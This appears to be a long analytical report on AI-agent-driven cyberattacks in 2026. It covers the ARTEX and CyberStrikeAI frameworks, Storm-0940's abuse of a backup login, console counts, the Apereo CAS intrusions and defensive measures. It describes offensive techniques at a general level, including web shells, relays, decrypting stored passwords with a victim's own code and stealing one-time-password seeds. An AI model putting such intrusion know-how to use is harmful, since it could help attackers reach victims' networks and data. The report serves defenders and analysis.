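| Programs on victims' machines | Can control implants | Leaves no ARTEX program there |
| End of the original open-source version | 26 November 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| Paid version | CyberStrikeAI Pro, sold by ThreatBook | ARTEX PRO, seller not publicly named |

The main technical difference between the tools is that CyberStrikeAI has a system for controlling implants on victims' computers, which Kaspersky saw in use. ARTEX runs entirely on the attacker's server, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), so a search of a victim's computers won't find the framework itself. An attacker can still use ARTEX to plant other programs. Microsoft says the six groups used ARTEX to explore networks, attack passwords and exploit web applications.

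The FBI says ARTEX's heavy traffic may set off alarms, but warns that the attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds, a pace a person would find hard to sustain for that long while reading the results.

### The models attackers chose

The FBI found that cheap DeepSeek Flash models were the most common on attackers' installations. This is some of the best public evidence of which models attackers actually run, rather than which they could run. But the alert's phrase "dominating usage" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent.

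The FBI attributes the models' popularity to their balance of abilities, their low cost, and the weak guardrails mentioned earlier. Cost matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent sends the model a new request at nearly every step, often with the earlier results attached. If one model costs a twentieth as much as another, an attacker can use it to try 20 times as many targets for the same money.

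Some attackers don't pay for the AI models they use. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. Attackers using stolen keys have little reason to choose the cheapest model, so the FBI's explanation probably fits paying attackers best.

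### Storm-0940 and the stolen backup login

The most prominent example of ARTEX's use is in Microsoft's 21 October account of the group Storm-0940. The group abused the login of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup application to get into customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026) links the group to China and lists defence, finance, government and technology companies among its targets.

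Like the internet provider's web application, a backup application has its own login so that it can work without an employee logging in. Many customers may have allowed this login to access their email and other data.

Storm-0940 obtained the application's login and used it to try to enter one customer's systems after another. The FBI counts attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that Microsoft 365 gives to each organization. In some cases, the group gave itself the highest administrator rights. It also added secret passwords to other applications, which would let it return after the victim blocked the original login.

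The 2,250 figure counts attempts, so the number of organizations that lost data could be much smaller. Focused Hunts describes a way into "hundreds of company accounts".

ARTEX's contribution is harder to judge. Microsoft says it accelerated the attack, which is plausible, but a short script could have tried one stolen login at 2,250 tenants. An agent would have been more useful after a successful sign-in, because each organization has different applications, administrators and permissions. Focused Hunts compares the attack to a burglar giving a contractor's master key to a tireless robot. In that comparison, most of the damage comes from the master key, which a human burglar could also have used, though more slowly.

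YAC News found that the FBI's alert credits Microsoft for the ConnectWise case, so the alert does not independently confirm Microsoft's account. Microsoft is also the source of the alert's statement that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

In both the break-in at the internet provider and this campaign, the attackers took over access that an application already had. At the provider it was access to a subscriber database, and in this campaign it was access to customers' Microsoft 365 data. That method is very common, and the two attacks otherwise look different. Storm-0940 worked almost entirely through cloud accounts, while the provider's attackers planted web shells on Linux servers.

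### Counting the consoles

On 8 October, Autumn-27 wrote that the attacks had nothing to do with the author and that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorized testing. Autumn-27 also wrote that the project would receive no more updates and become closed source. The public code disappeared from GitHub at about the same time.

Researchers at the security company Intezer then counted the ARTEX consoles that appeared on the internet. They searched scan data from 1 June to 24 November for ARTEX's favicon, the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title. Every version comes with the same icon, including the English translation and renamed copies such as ScopeWeaver, so this search finds many consoles that a search for the word "ARTEX" would miss.

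They found 8,427 consoles, each at a different IP address. About 90 percent of them (7,596) first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles had risen from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

ARTEX spread much faster after the code was removed than before, but the figures are weak evidence that the removal caused this. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". However, the growth had already begun. The researchers saw 831 consoles before 8 October. Fewer than 10 new ones appeared each week in August, so nearly 800 of the 831 must have appeared from the start of September onwards, or roughly 145 a week. ARTEX also became famous in October and November, as Microsoft, the FBI and others warned about it. Many people would probably have tried it then even if the original had stayed online.

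The total is a poor estimate of the number of users. Someone who moves a console to a new server counts twice, and the typical console was reachable for only eight days. If 100 people had each used a new address every week for six weeks, they would account for 600 consoles. On the other hand, the scans miss consoles behind firewalls and any whose operators have changed the icon.

Other counts support the upward trend. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) puts the number of exposed installations of the tool at 1,465 in early November, based on scans by the company Censys. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security threats, looked for 15 AI attack frameworks and found about 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). ARTEX made up around 70 percent of these on most days, which would be roughly 2,900 that day.

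Intezer's researchers also counted about 4,200, but for ARTEX alone and over a week. Consoles appear and disappear so quickly that a weekly count should be higher than a daily one, so the two results are compatible.

### What a console count says about attacks

As with the CyberStrikeAI servers that Team Cymru found, many of these consoles may belong to people who aren't attacking anyone. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs from the security company's own tests. Warnings about a dangerous tool also lead security companies to install it, so part of the growth in October and November may have come from people trying to defend against ARTEX.

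Shadowserver has some evidence of what the servers do from its honeypots, decoy computers that have no real users and record whoever contacts them. Between 9 and 23 November, the honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses running AI attack frameworks. That is about 2 percent of the 4,200 installations exposed on 23 November, and a smaller share of all the addresses that ran a framework during those two weeks.

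The share of installations that belong to attackers may be higher or lower than 2 percent. An attacker who goes after one chosen company has no reason to contact a honeypot. Others send their traffic through different addresses, and ReversingLabs found that ARTEX agents could replace blocked addresses within minutes. On the other hand, some of the 80 might belong to researchers scanning the internet.

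A count of victims would be more useful, but victims often don't know which tool an attacker used. Even a reliable count of consoles would be a poor substitute, because one attacker can have many targets. Storm-0940 tried to get into more than 2,250 tenants in a single campaign. A drop of 1,000 consoles would make little difference to the number of victims if the people who stopped running them were students.

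### Whether withdrawing a tool is worth it

The withdrawal did not stop the abuse of ARTEX. As with CyberStrikeAI, copies of the open-source code stayed in circulation. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many as the original had received in its first ten weeks.

There is still a reasonable case for withdrawing such a tool. An author who keeps publishing improvements after learning of attacks on banks and governments helps the attackers along with everyone else. Ending the project stops that help, and honest users who already have the software lose little.

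The benefit depends on whether somebody else takes over the work. One successor's GitHub page describes it as a continuously maintained version of the original, and the number of exposed AntiFox installations rose from a handful to around 200 in about a week. The author may also still be working on ARTEX, since "closed source" could mean that development continues in private. It isn't known whether Autumn-27 is connected to the paid ARTEX PRO.

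Withdrawing a tool also sends users to copies from strangers, and the danger ThreatBook warned of was real in ARTEX's case. YAC News reports that one ready-made package of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control the computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 exposed installations were running it in early November. Fear of such backdoors might deter some criminals, but it is a bad way to protect the public because the same package could harm authorized testers.

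Timing probably matters most. Removing the code in August, when researchers saw fewer than ten new consoles a week, would have left far fewer copies in circulation. But the FBI dates the first malicious use to that month, so the author would have had to act within weeks of publication, on very little evidence. Giving the software only to verified customers from the start would have avoided the problem, but would also have excluded many students and independent researchers.

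ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI may be a better test. Shadowserver scans daily for exposed CyberStrikeAI installations and was finding around 500 a day in the week before the withdrawal. If that number falls while other frameworks keep growing, the withdrawal may have had some effect, although users like the provider's attackers could have moved to ARTEX.

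## How the intrusion compares with other AI-assisted attacks

Breakout time is the usual measure of how fast a break-in is. According to *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), the American security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when it reported an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes. By 2024 the average had fallen to 48 minutes. For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. These figures cover attacks by criminals rather than by states, and CrowdStrike has not updated them since. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) announced another report, on the year to June 2026, but the announcement gives no new average.

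### Whether 13 minutes is fast

If the figures are taken at face value, the attackers at the internet provider took less than half the average time, but about 29 times as long as the fastest time on record.

The two companies measure different intervals, though. CrowdStrike starts timing when an attacker first gets in. Microsoft starts later, at the first recovered command, which makes the provider's attackers look faster than they were. But CrowdStrike stops timing when the attacker reaches a second machine, while Microsoft's 13 minutes run until the attackers had web shells on three more machines.

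An average is also a poor guide to what is normal. If nine attackers each break out in 10 minutes and a tenth takes 200, the average is 29 minutes, but an attacker who took 13 would be slower than nine of the ten. CrowdStrike's cases may not be so lopsided, but a few slow intrusions could easily raise the average well above the time most attackers took.

The 27-second case also shows that some attackers were very fast before the current frameworks spread. It happened in 2025, when CyberStrikeAI had been public for a few weeks at most and ARTEX had not come out. An attacker who has a stolen password and a prepared script can reach a second machine almost as soon as the script starts. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had called the 27 seconds machine speed, but Columbus quotes him correcting this in September 2026 to "human speed with better tools".

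Data theft can be just as quick. In one 2025 intrusion, data began leaving the victim's network within four minutes of the attacker's first access. In CrowdStrike's August report, a group that tricks employees by phone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Someone who logs in as an employee may see useful files at once, so these attackers probably had less to work out than the intruders at the provider, who had to find their way into a database.

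Other companies have reported slower record times. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers in its fastest cases took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft. That figure probably describes a group of fast cases rather than a single one.

The closest match to the provider's case is a July 2026 attack on an Amazon honeypot, a decoy system. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said an AI agent carried out the full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The agent made no syntax errors in 94 recorded events and sometimes responded to a result in under half a second, which is too fast for a person. Microsoft has not published comparable response times for the intrusion at the provider. Because honeypots are meant to attract attackers, they may also be easier to break into than a working company's network.

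| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, fastest of 2025 | First access | Movement to a second machine | 27 seconds |
| CrowdStrike, average for 2025 | First access | Movement to a second machine | 29 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, one theft in 2025 | First access | Data starts to leave | Within 4 minutes |
| Unit 42, fastest cases | First access | Data theft | 72 minutes |
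| Amazon's honeypot, July 2026 | Start of the attack | End of the attack | 12 minutes 42 seconds |
| Internet provider | First recovered command | Web shells on three peer servers | 13 minutes |

Thirteen minutes is fast but not extraordinary. The amount the provider's attackers did in that time is more unusual than their speed. A 27-second breakout may involve a single prepared step, whereas these attackers got into a database and three more servers.

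Counting commands would measure that work better. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At that rate, an agent would issue 325 commands in 13 minutes. But agents' speeds vary a lot, and the ARTEX intrusion that Huntress timed ran at less than a fifth of that rate.

CrowdStrike's latest average breakout time is 29 minutes. The company now wants to replace the measure, and its president, Michael Sentonas, exaggerated when he told a conference that there was "no gap left to measure". CrowdStrike's next figures may also be hard to compare with its old ones. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that earlier editions of the August report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition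 includes automated attacks. If CrowdStrike makes the same change to its breakout average, the average could fall even if no attacker gets faster.

### Three organizations in five days

On 7 December, six days after Microsoft's report, CrowdStrike described an AI-assisted campaign against users of Apereo CAS, free single sign-on software that lets an employee log in once and then use many of the company's applications. An attacker who controls the login server may be able to get into all of them.

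*Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a single attacker broke into three organizations between 4 and 9 October. The attacker probably got in through a flaw that let a visitor run instructions on the login server without logging in. As in the break-in at the internet provider, the flaw has no entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. *CrowdStrike warns of AI-assisted attacks on Apereo CAS* (Lagonsin, 2026) points out that this makes the flaw harder for scanning programs to detect.

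The first victim was an American logistics company. The attacker copied its user directory, changed four passwords, and created login tickets for six other applications. The login software ran in a container, which is sealed off from the rest of the computer. The attacker tried to break out of the container, but CrowdStrike found no sign that this worked.

At the second, a multinational insurer, the attacker gained control of two neighbouring machines and stole about 9,000 seeds for one-time passwords. A seed is the secret that an employee's phone uses to calculate the six-digit code for each login. A thief with a copy can calculate the same codes and may no longer need the phone. The attacker also took keys for signing login messages, tried to build a tunnel out through the company's proxy server, and deleted tools and scripts at the end. The tunnel resembles the relay at the internet provider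 because in both cases the attacker tried to use a machine that was allowed to connect to the outside.

The third victim, an American insurer, had three login servers that shared the work. Here the attacker installed no malware and relied on software already there. The configuration files held encrypted passwords, which only the insurer's own code could decrypt. The attacker found that code and decrypted the passwords in about six minutes.

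Johnson and Lagonsin both describe this as reverse engineering. According to Lagonsin's more detailed account, the attacker loaded the insurer's code into memory and used it to do the decryption, rather than working out how the encryption functioned. Finding the right code among the application's files and calling it correctly takes skill, but much less than breaking or rebuilding the encryption. The provider's attackers similarly used the application's own helper code to query the database.

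One of the decrypted passwords gave the attacker access to Active Directory. The attacker then requested tickets for six service accounts, which programs use to log in. With such a ticket, an attacker can guess the account's password on another computer, without causing failed logins that would alert the victim. Johnson treats the six accounts as successfully attacked, while Lagonsin mentions only attempts. The guessing might have failed against a strong password. The attacker also stole other passwords and a certificate's private key. The whole session lasted 74 minutes.

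That time is better compared with the "few hours" at the internet provider than with the 13 minutes, because it and the "few hours" each cover most of an intrusion. The third Apereo attack was therefore probably faster than the one on the internet provider.

### Signs of a person between the bursts

CrowdStrike's main evidence for a human operator is the timing of the commands. They arrived seconds apart in bursts, followed by a pause of several minutes, after which the attack had a new objective. CrowdStrike concluded that an AI model probably generated commands and diagnosed failures while a person guided it. Meyers told Johnson that the operator did more than "point at the target and hit go".

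Pauses can also come from a slow model, a scan that takes several minutes, or an agent revising its plan, as CyberStrikeAI's replanner does. A slow model would cause pauses at random points, not mainly before a change of objective, but a replanning agent is harder to rule out. CrowdStrike's conclusion is reasonable, though it would be stronger with the operator's messages to the model.

The attacks also became faster and more complex from the first to the third. Johnson reports that the operator used stolen data to plan later attacks and fixed tools that had failed. The operator seems to have learned from earlier attacks, but three attacks are too few to be sure, and the third victim may have been easier to attack using the software already on its servers.

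CrowdStrike draws two conclusions about skill that are hard to reconcile. It writes that "the skill barrier for this class of attack has effectively collapsed", but Meyers calls the operator a "more savvy user" and finds guided attacks like this more worrying because the person adds information. If the operator's experience made the campaign so effective, the campaign isn't evidence that a beginner would have done as well. The FortiGate campaign is a better test of what AI does for a less skilled attacker, and that attacker usually gave up when a plan failed.

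CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker used a customized version of GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. This is plausible because GLM-5.2 gained full control of a test network at least once in Booz Allen's tests without any framework. The coverage contains no explanation of how CrowdStrike recognized the model and nothing that connects the attacker to CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX.

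The three attacks differed in their ports, their methods of running commands, and the short status labels their tools printed. CrowdStrike still attributed them to one attacker because they repeatedly focused on Apereo, shared some servers, and contained bits of language that suggest a Turkish speaker, though the working hours did not clearly match Turkey's. The shared servers are probably CrowdStrike's best evidence, because one operator can leave different traces in each attack if a model writes new commands for each victim. Microsoft's seven similar intrusions, by contrast, had matching labels but no known shared server.

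### What Microsoft thought in March

The intrusion Microsoft reported in December would have been unusual at the start of the year. In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that attackers mainly used AI to produce text, code or media. They used it to draft fraudulent emails, translate messages, fix malware and summarize stolen data, while people chose the goals and targets and decided whether to launch an attack.

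According to the same assessment, attackers typically used AI as a research assistant after a break-in. It helped them understand an unfamiliar network, interpret an error message or decide more quickly where to move next, but it did not carry out the movement itself. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use, which it attributed mostly to unreliable results and operational risk. Its most advanced example was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that used agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware.

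The FortiGate campaign, which had ended only weeks earlier, fits this description well.

By October, Microsoft was much more alarmed. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI had compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that this included finding passwords, moving between machines and taking data. Skilled attackers now needed to intervene little, and some were starting to move to fully autonomous attacks.

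Microsoft's starting point of "days" is doubtful, at least for movement between machines. The average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike, which is how long intruders take to move from the first compromised machine to another, was already under two hours in 2018. Microsoft may have meant the whole process of exploring a network and taking what is valuable, which can take much longer.

The annual report mostly covers July 2025 to June 2026, so about two thirds of that period had passed before the March assessment. Some of the change may therefore reflect a different emphasis rather than new attacks. The events of the autumn are stronger evidence that the attacks themselves changed. On 21 October, Microsoft described Storm-0940's use of ARTEX as an "AI-driven, large-scale" campaign, the kind of activity it had not seen in March. *Microsoft slaat alarm over ai-cyberaanvallen* (Monterie, 2026)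 reports that Microsoft held an urgent meeting the same day with about 200 security chiefs from around the world.

Microsoft's view of how widespread AI agents are changed more than its view of who directs the attacks. In late November, it still said the six groups that abused ARTEX were speeding up work they already did. A week later, it declined to call the attack on the internet provider autonomous. Both judgements are close to its view in March that people direct the attacks and AI makes them quicker.

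Columbus reports that by October, CrowdStrike's threat hunters had recorded three times as many agent-driven intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) reports that Meyers counted 26 attackers using agents in 30 days. The security company Rapid7, however, found that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt agents. These findings are compatible because agent-driven attacks can triple and still be a small share of the total.

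### The four cases side by side

The table compares the break-in at the provider with the Apereo campaign and the two earlier campaigns connected to CyberStrikeAI.

| Case | Way in | Human role | Measured time | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Commands run through a custom PHP application, by an unknown method | Unknown | 7 minutes to subscriber records and 13 to three peer servers, from the first recovered command | Contact with a CyberStrikeAI console, and quick corrections after failures |
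| FortiGate firewalls | Reused passwords on exposed login pages | A person asked for plans and tried to follow them | More than 600 devices in 39 days | AI-written plans and some of the attacker's requests, found on an open server |
| Education bodies | A compromised SQL Server, entered by hand | A person chose the targets and goals | Less than an hour for the final spread and data export | An implant whose commands Kaspersky connected to CyberStrikeAI |
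| Apereo users | Probably a flaw in the login software | A person probably steered between bursts | 6 minutes to decrypt passwords, and 74 minutes for the third session | The rhythm of the commands, and a probable GLM model |

In all four cases, the attackers made much of their progress by using login details they found along the way, which is an old method. Meyers told Johnson that AI is largely "just doing what we already know", which agrees with Microsoft's assessment of the break-in at the provider.

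No investigator has shown that AI ran any of these attacks from beginning to end. A person clearly took part in the FortiGate campaign and very probably did in the attacks on the education bodies and Apereo users. The break-in at the provider is the only case in which investigators have not published a view of what the person did. The AI could have acted more autonomously there than in the other three cases, but the lack of a published view is not evidence that it did.

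The attackers differed most in how they handled failure. The FortiGate attacker usually moved on to another victim, while the attackers at the provider and in the Apereo campaign repaired their tools or found another route. Better models could explain this difference, since the FortiGate campaign ran in January and February and the Apereo attacks came in October. But the later attackers may also have been more skilled, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

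The attackers can't be fairly ranked by the times in the table, because the FortiGate figure measures how many victims one attacker could reach, while the others measure progress inside a single network.

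## What a 13-minute intrusion asks of defenders

The attackers who broke into the internet provider relied on old weaknesses, and most of the measures that could have stopped them are also old. Some of these measures work however fast the attacker is, but others help only if somebody responds before the intrusion is over, and a 13-minute intrusion leaves little time for that.

### Which measure could have stopped each step

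The attackers started by running commands through the PHP application. If the flaw was in the provider's own code, installing updates promptly would probably not have prevented this, because no supplier issues updates for that code. The provider could have paid a specialist to review it. If only employees used the application, the provider could also have put it behind a VPN, where strangers couldn't reach it.

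This step was also the first chance to notice the attack, since a web application seldom needs to start a shell. ThreatRoundup advises treating any shell launched by PHP, Java or Node.js as an incident until proven otherwise. Some applications start one legitimately, for example to resize a photograph, so an administrator has to list those cases first. A careful intruder might avoid setting off an alarm based on this rule, because PHP can read files and query a database without a shell. The provider's attackers began by identifying the account and the kernel, which intruders usually do through a shell, so the alarm would probably have gone off early.

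Next, the attackers read the database password. ThreatRoundup tells owners of small websites to keep such passwords out of files the web server can read. This is difficult because the application still needs the password to log in. A company can keep the password in a separate service that gives it to the application on request, but an intruder who controls the application can make the same request. The service still helps because it can record each request and issue passwords that soon expire.

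A stronger arrangement puts a small program between the web application and the database. Only that program has the password, and it answers only a few fixed requests, such as "show the customer with this account number". An intruder could still look up customers one at a time, but could not count the whole table or join it to another. Thousands of lookups in a few minutes would also be easy to spot.

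ThreatRoundup recommends that a database accept connections only from the servers that need it. This would have stopped the attackers from using the stolen password on a peer server that did not need the database. It would not have blocked the queries at seven minutes, because they came from a server that needed access.

The attackers' failed logins could have given them away. People often mistype passwords, but an application uses a stored one, so several failures in a row from the same application mean that something is broken or someone is guessing. The attackers also read the database's schema, which was suspicious because a finished web application tends to send the same kinds of query every day, and few of them look up which tables exist.

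A change to the upload handler might have prevented all three web shells. If the peer servers had saved uploaded files in a folder where the web server doesn't run scripts, the attackers could have uploaded a PHP file but not run it. An alert for new scripts added outside a planned software release would have revealed the shells, but only after the attackers had placed them.

ThreatRoundup advises restricting every server's outgoing traffic to approved destinations. That could have prevented the relay, which depended on one peer server with looser rules. Defenders watching the firewall's records could also have treated the attackers' failed outbound connections as a warning.

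ThreatRoundup also recommends an alert when a server starts forwarding traffic for its peers or accepting connections in a new way. That alert could have revealed the relay.

### Why deleting the web shell is not enough

If the provider's staff had found a web shell at minute 20 and deleted it, the attackers would still have had the database password, the shells on the other servers and the original way in. ThreatRoundup advises replacing every database password, API key (a password that one program uses with another) and SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to a server remotely) that the application could read. The staff should assume the attackers copied all of them, because a program can read a folder full of such files in a second.

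The staff have to cut the server off or close the hole before they change the password, because attackers who can still run commands through the application can read the new password from the same place. The staff also have to end any open database sessions, since a session that began with the old password can often continue after the change.

*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that organizations often leave stolen credentials active because replacing them might interrupt a service. Several programs may share one password, and when it changes, each stops working until someone gives it the new one. An intruder with a working password can return later and skip the early steps of the break-in. The essay also describes security teams that wipe one machine without realizing that the attacker has already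 moved to another.

Deleting the shell too quickly can also destroy evidence. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells organizations to practise preserving files, disk images and memory. Disconnecting a server from the network stops the intruder and preserves the memory, which switching the server off would erase.

### Microsoft's advice

Maniath and Jasmin's guidance on how to "detect, contain, and mitigate similar activity" includes search queries for Defender XDR, a Microsoft product that collects security data from an organization's computers and searches it for attacks. ThreatRoundup reproduces the queries in four guides. One covers the network addresses and the web shell from the provider's case. The others help defenders find web applications that start batches of labelled commands, applications that read files containing passwords and keys,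 and rapid bursts of commands together with an internal relay.

The searches for behaviour will probably stay useful longer than the addresses or the web shell's digital fingerprint, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes and alter a file's fingerprint by changing a single character. Italy's cybersecurity agency saw a more serious form of this problem in attacks that used six AI agents, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). The agents sometimes wrote malicious code during the attack to get past security tools, and a list of known files can't include code that has just been written.

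Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice. It filed the report under Defender and two of its other products: Sentinel, which stores and searches security records, and Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. Companies that already pay Microsoft can follow the advice most easily. By contrast, setting a web server not to run uploaded scripts costs almost nothing and brings Microsoft no revenue.

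This doesn't make the advice bad. Other companies' products can also detect a web application starting a shell, and CISA, which doesn't sell security products, recommends similar monitoring.

### What CISA and other governments advise

CISA's alert, to which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed, carries the date 30 November and went out to subscribers the next morning. Because CISA found that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods, its recommendations are ordinary:

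- **Less exposure:** take systems off the internet where possible, install updates, require logins that resist phishing, give every account the fewest permissions it needs, and divide the network into separate parts.
- **Better detection:** copy logs to a separate, protected system, and watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
- **A practised response:** rehearse plans for attacks that use these frameworks, and name the people who may carry out containment steps that the organization has approved and tested beforehand.

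Some of these measures would not have helped the provider. Stronger logins for employees don't protect a password that a program uses, and updates don't fix custom code. Fewer permissions and a divided network would have helped more. The separate logs might also have helped the investigation, since Microsoft could time the intrusion only from the first command it recovered.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached nearly the same conclusion a week earlier. It found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, but that AI gives organizations that neglect the basics less margin for error, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The two agencies probably share much of their information, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

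Even when attackers use the same methods, the same defences may not be enough. A folder that won't run scripts works equally well against slow and fast attackers, but an analyst who reads alerts every half hour might stop a slow attacker and miss a fast one. When attackers had less time for each target, a company could hope that nobody would look at one badly configured server, but an agent can check every server it can reach.

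The attackers' speed helps defenders in one way, by making attacks easier to detect. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zorz (2026) observes that attackers who use these frameworks "trade stealth for speed", which fits the FBI's warning about ARTEX's heavy traffic.

Defenders gain little by watching for a single framework. An alarm that recognized only ARTEX, the most common one, would miss more than half of the servers that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security linked to AI-enabled attack tools. The Centre's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) found that ARTEX accounted for about 46 percent of those servers, CyberStrikeAI for 28 percent and PentAGI for 14 percent.

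The Canadian centre also says that attacks are not yet fully autonomous, because people still choose targets, set goals and oversee the work. Italy's agency described agents that compromised large numbers of systems in parallel within hours, without human help. The two statements may be compatible if the Italian agency meant that the agents worked without help between human decisions.

Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, warned that cheap autonomous attacks might bring an "avalanche" of new attacks. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, but Otto's account of the Swiss warning doesn't include any different advice.

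A large increase in attacks would be a problem even for companies with good alarms, because the same staff would have to examine more alarms. Outside help is already in greater demand. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, relays a Reuters report that companies that investigate break-ins had seen 30 to 100 percent more break-ins over the past month than a year earlier.

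### A 13-minute window, worked through

Faster attacks are the main argument for automatic containment, in which software disconnects a server or blocks an account without waiting for a person. MalwareTech's essay offers a useful test of that argument, which is to measure the whole time from the first alert until the attacker is cut off. Examining the alert takes up only part of that time. In many companies, the security team can declare an emergency but needs another department's agreement before it takes a server offline.

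The table applies this to the provider's case. All its times are assumptions, and the clock starts at the first recovered command. An alarm goes off after one minute because the PHP application has started a shell, and disconnecting the server takes two minutes.

| Response | Alarm | Waiting and triage | Approval | Disconnection | Server cut off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | 1 min | 8 min | 15 min | 2 min | 26 min |
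| AI does the triage | 1 min | 1 min | 15 min | 2 min | 19 min |
| A person decides, with approval given in advance | 1 min | 8 min | None | 2 min | 11 min |
| Automatic | 1 min | None | None | 2 min | 3 min |

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. In this example, using AI for triage saves seven minutes, but the company still takes more than 13 minutes to respond. Approving the response in advance saves 15 minutes and requires no new technology. Only the automatic response happens before the attackers start querying subscriber records at about seven minutes.

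The result depends on the assumptions. In a company where alerts wait an hour for an analyst and approval takes two minutes, faster triage would be the better investment. In the essay's own example, cleaning up takes 30 minutes and the average attacker moves on after 29, so even an AI that examined alerts in milliseconds would be too late.

The 11-minute response could also come too late. The third web shell was in place by minute 13, so the first could have been there at minute nine. In that case, disconnecting the original server would leave the attackers a way in through a peer.

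A company that can't respond within 13 minutes should still try to respond within 30. The attackers were active for a few hours, so cutting them off at minute 26 could have prevented most of the later queries and perhaps the relay, although it would have been too late to protect the first records.

Greig also reports that Canadian officials described slower incidents, in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. The figure matches one that the FBI took from Microsoft, so the cases may be the same. A person has time to respond at that pace if the alarm goes off early and someone is on duty.

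### What false alarms cost

An automatic response can be wrong, and the company then disrupts its own service. Suppose a provider has 40 web servers and each produces one false shell alarm every ten days, which adds up to four a day, or 1,460 a year. If each alarm leads to a mistaken disconnection that costs $2,000 in lost work and annoyed customers, the total is about $2.9 million a year.

If the administrators list the innocent reasons for starting a shell and false alarms fall to one a month, the yearly cost drops to $24,000. If the provider has a 10 percent chance each year of a break-in that would cost $1 million, automatic disconnection is worth at most $100,000 a year to it. The rule pays for itself only after this work on the alarms, because before it the false alarms cost far more than the rule could save. These figures are invented too, but the number of false alarms can easily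 matter more than the speed of the response.

MalwareTech blames many failures on companies that switch on every possible alert. The security team then has a backlog, and the alert for a real attack waits with the rest. According to the essay, companies use the same slow process even for alerts that almost never have an innocent cause, such as those for a program copying passwords out of a computer's memory. Such alerts are the best candidates for an automatic response.

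The harm also depends on what the software disconnects. An internet provider can probably manage without its customer portal for half an hour. If the software cut off the system that checks subscribers' modems when they connect, thousands of households might lose their internet service. Smaller steps are often enough at first, such as blocking a server's outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses while a person looks at the alert. At the provider, that would have hindered the relay, but it might not have stopped the database queries.

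Attackers can also exploit automatic rules. If ten failed logins block an account, anyone who can reach the login page can lock out the account's owner. A rule that takes a whole server offline should depend on something an outsider can't easily fake.

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* discusses why attackers and defenders are in different positions. It starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". Deciding who may take the billing system offline on a busy afternoon is a political problem in this sense. If a defender's agent crashes a server, the defender has to explain it to the customers, whereas an attacker can try another victim.

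Some organizations accept the disruption when the danger is high enough. Otto reports that the Canadian government, after discovering activity by AI agents, warned that it might temporarily take some public web pages and services offline to install security updates. People made that decision and could warn the public first, but there is no time for either when software has to react within seconds.

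In its alert, CISA asks that named people have permission to act before an attack begins and that they have tested what they will do, which matches the third row of the table. It does not ask for automatic containment. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, sums up the advice as "advance authorization", which fits the alert better than the headline does.

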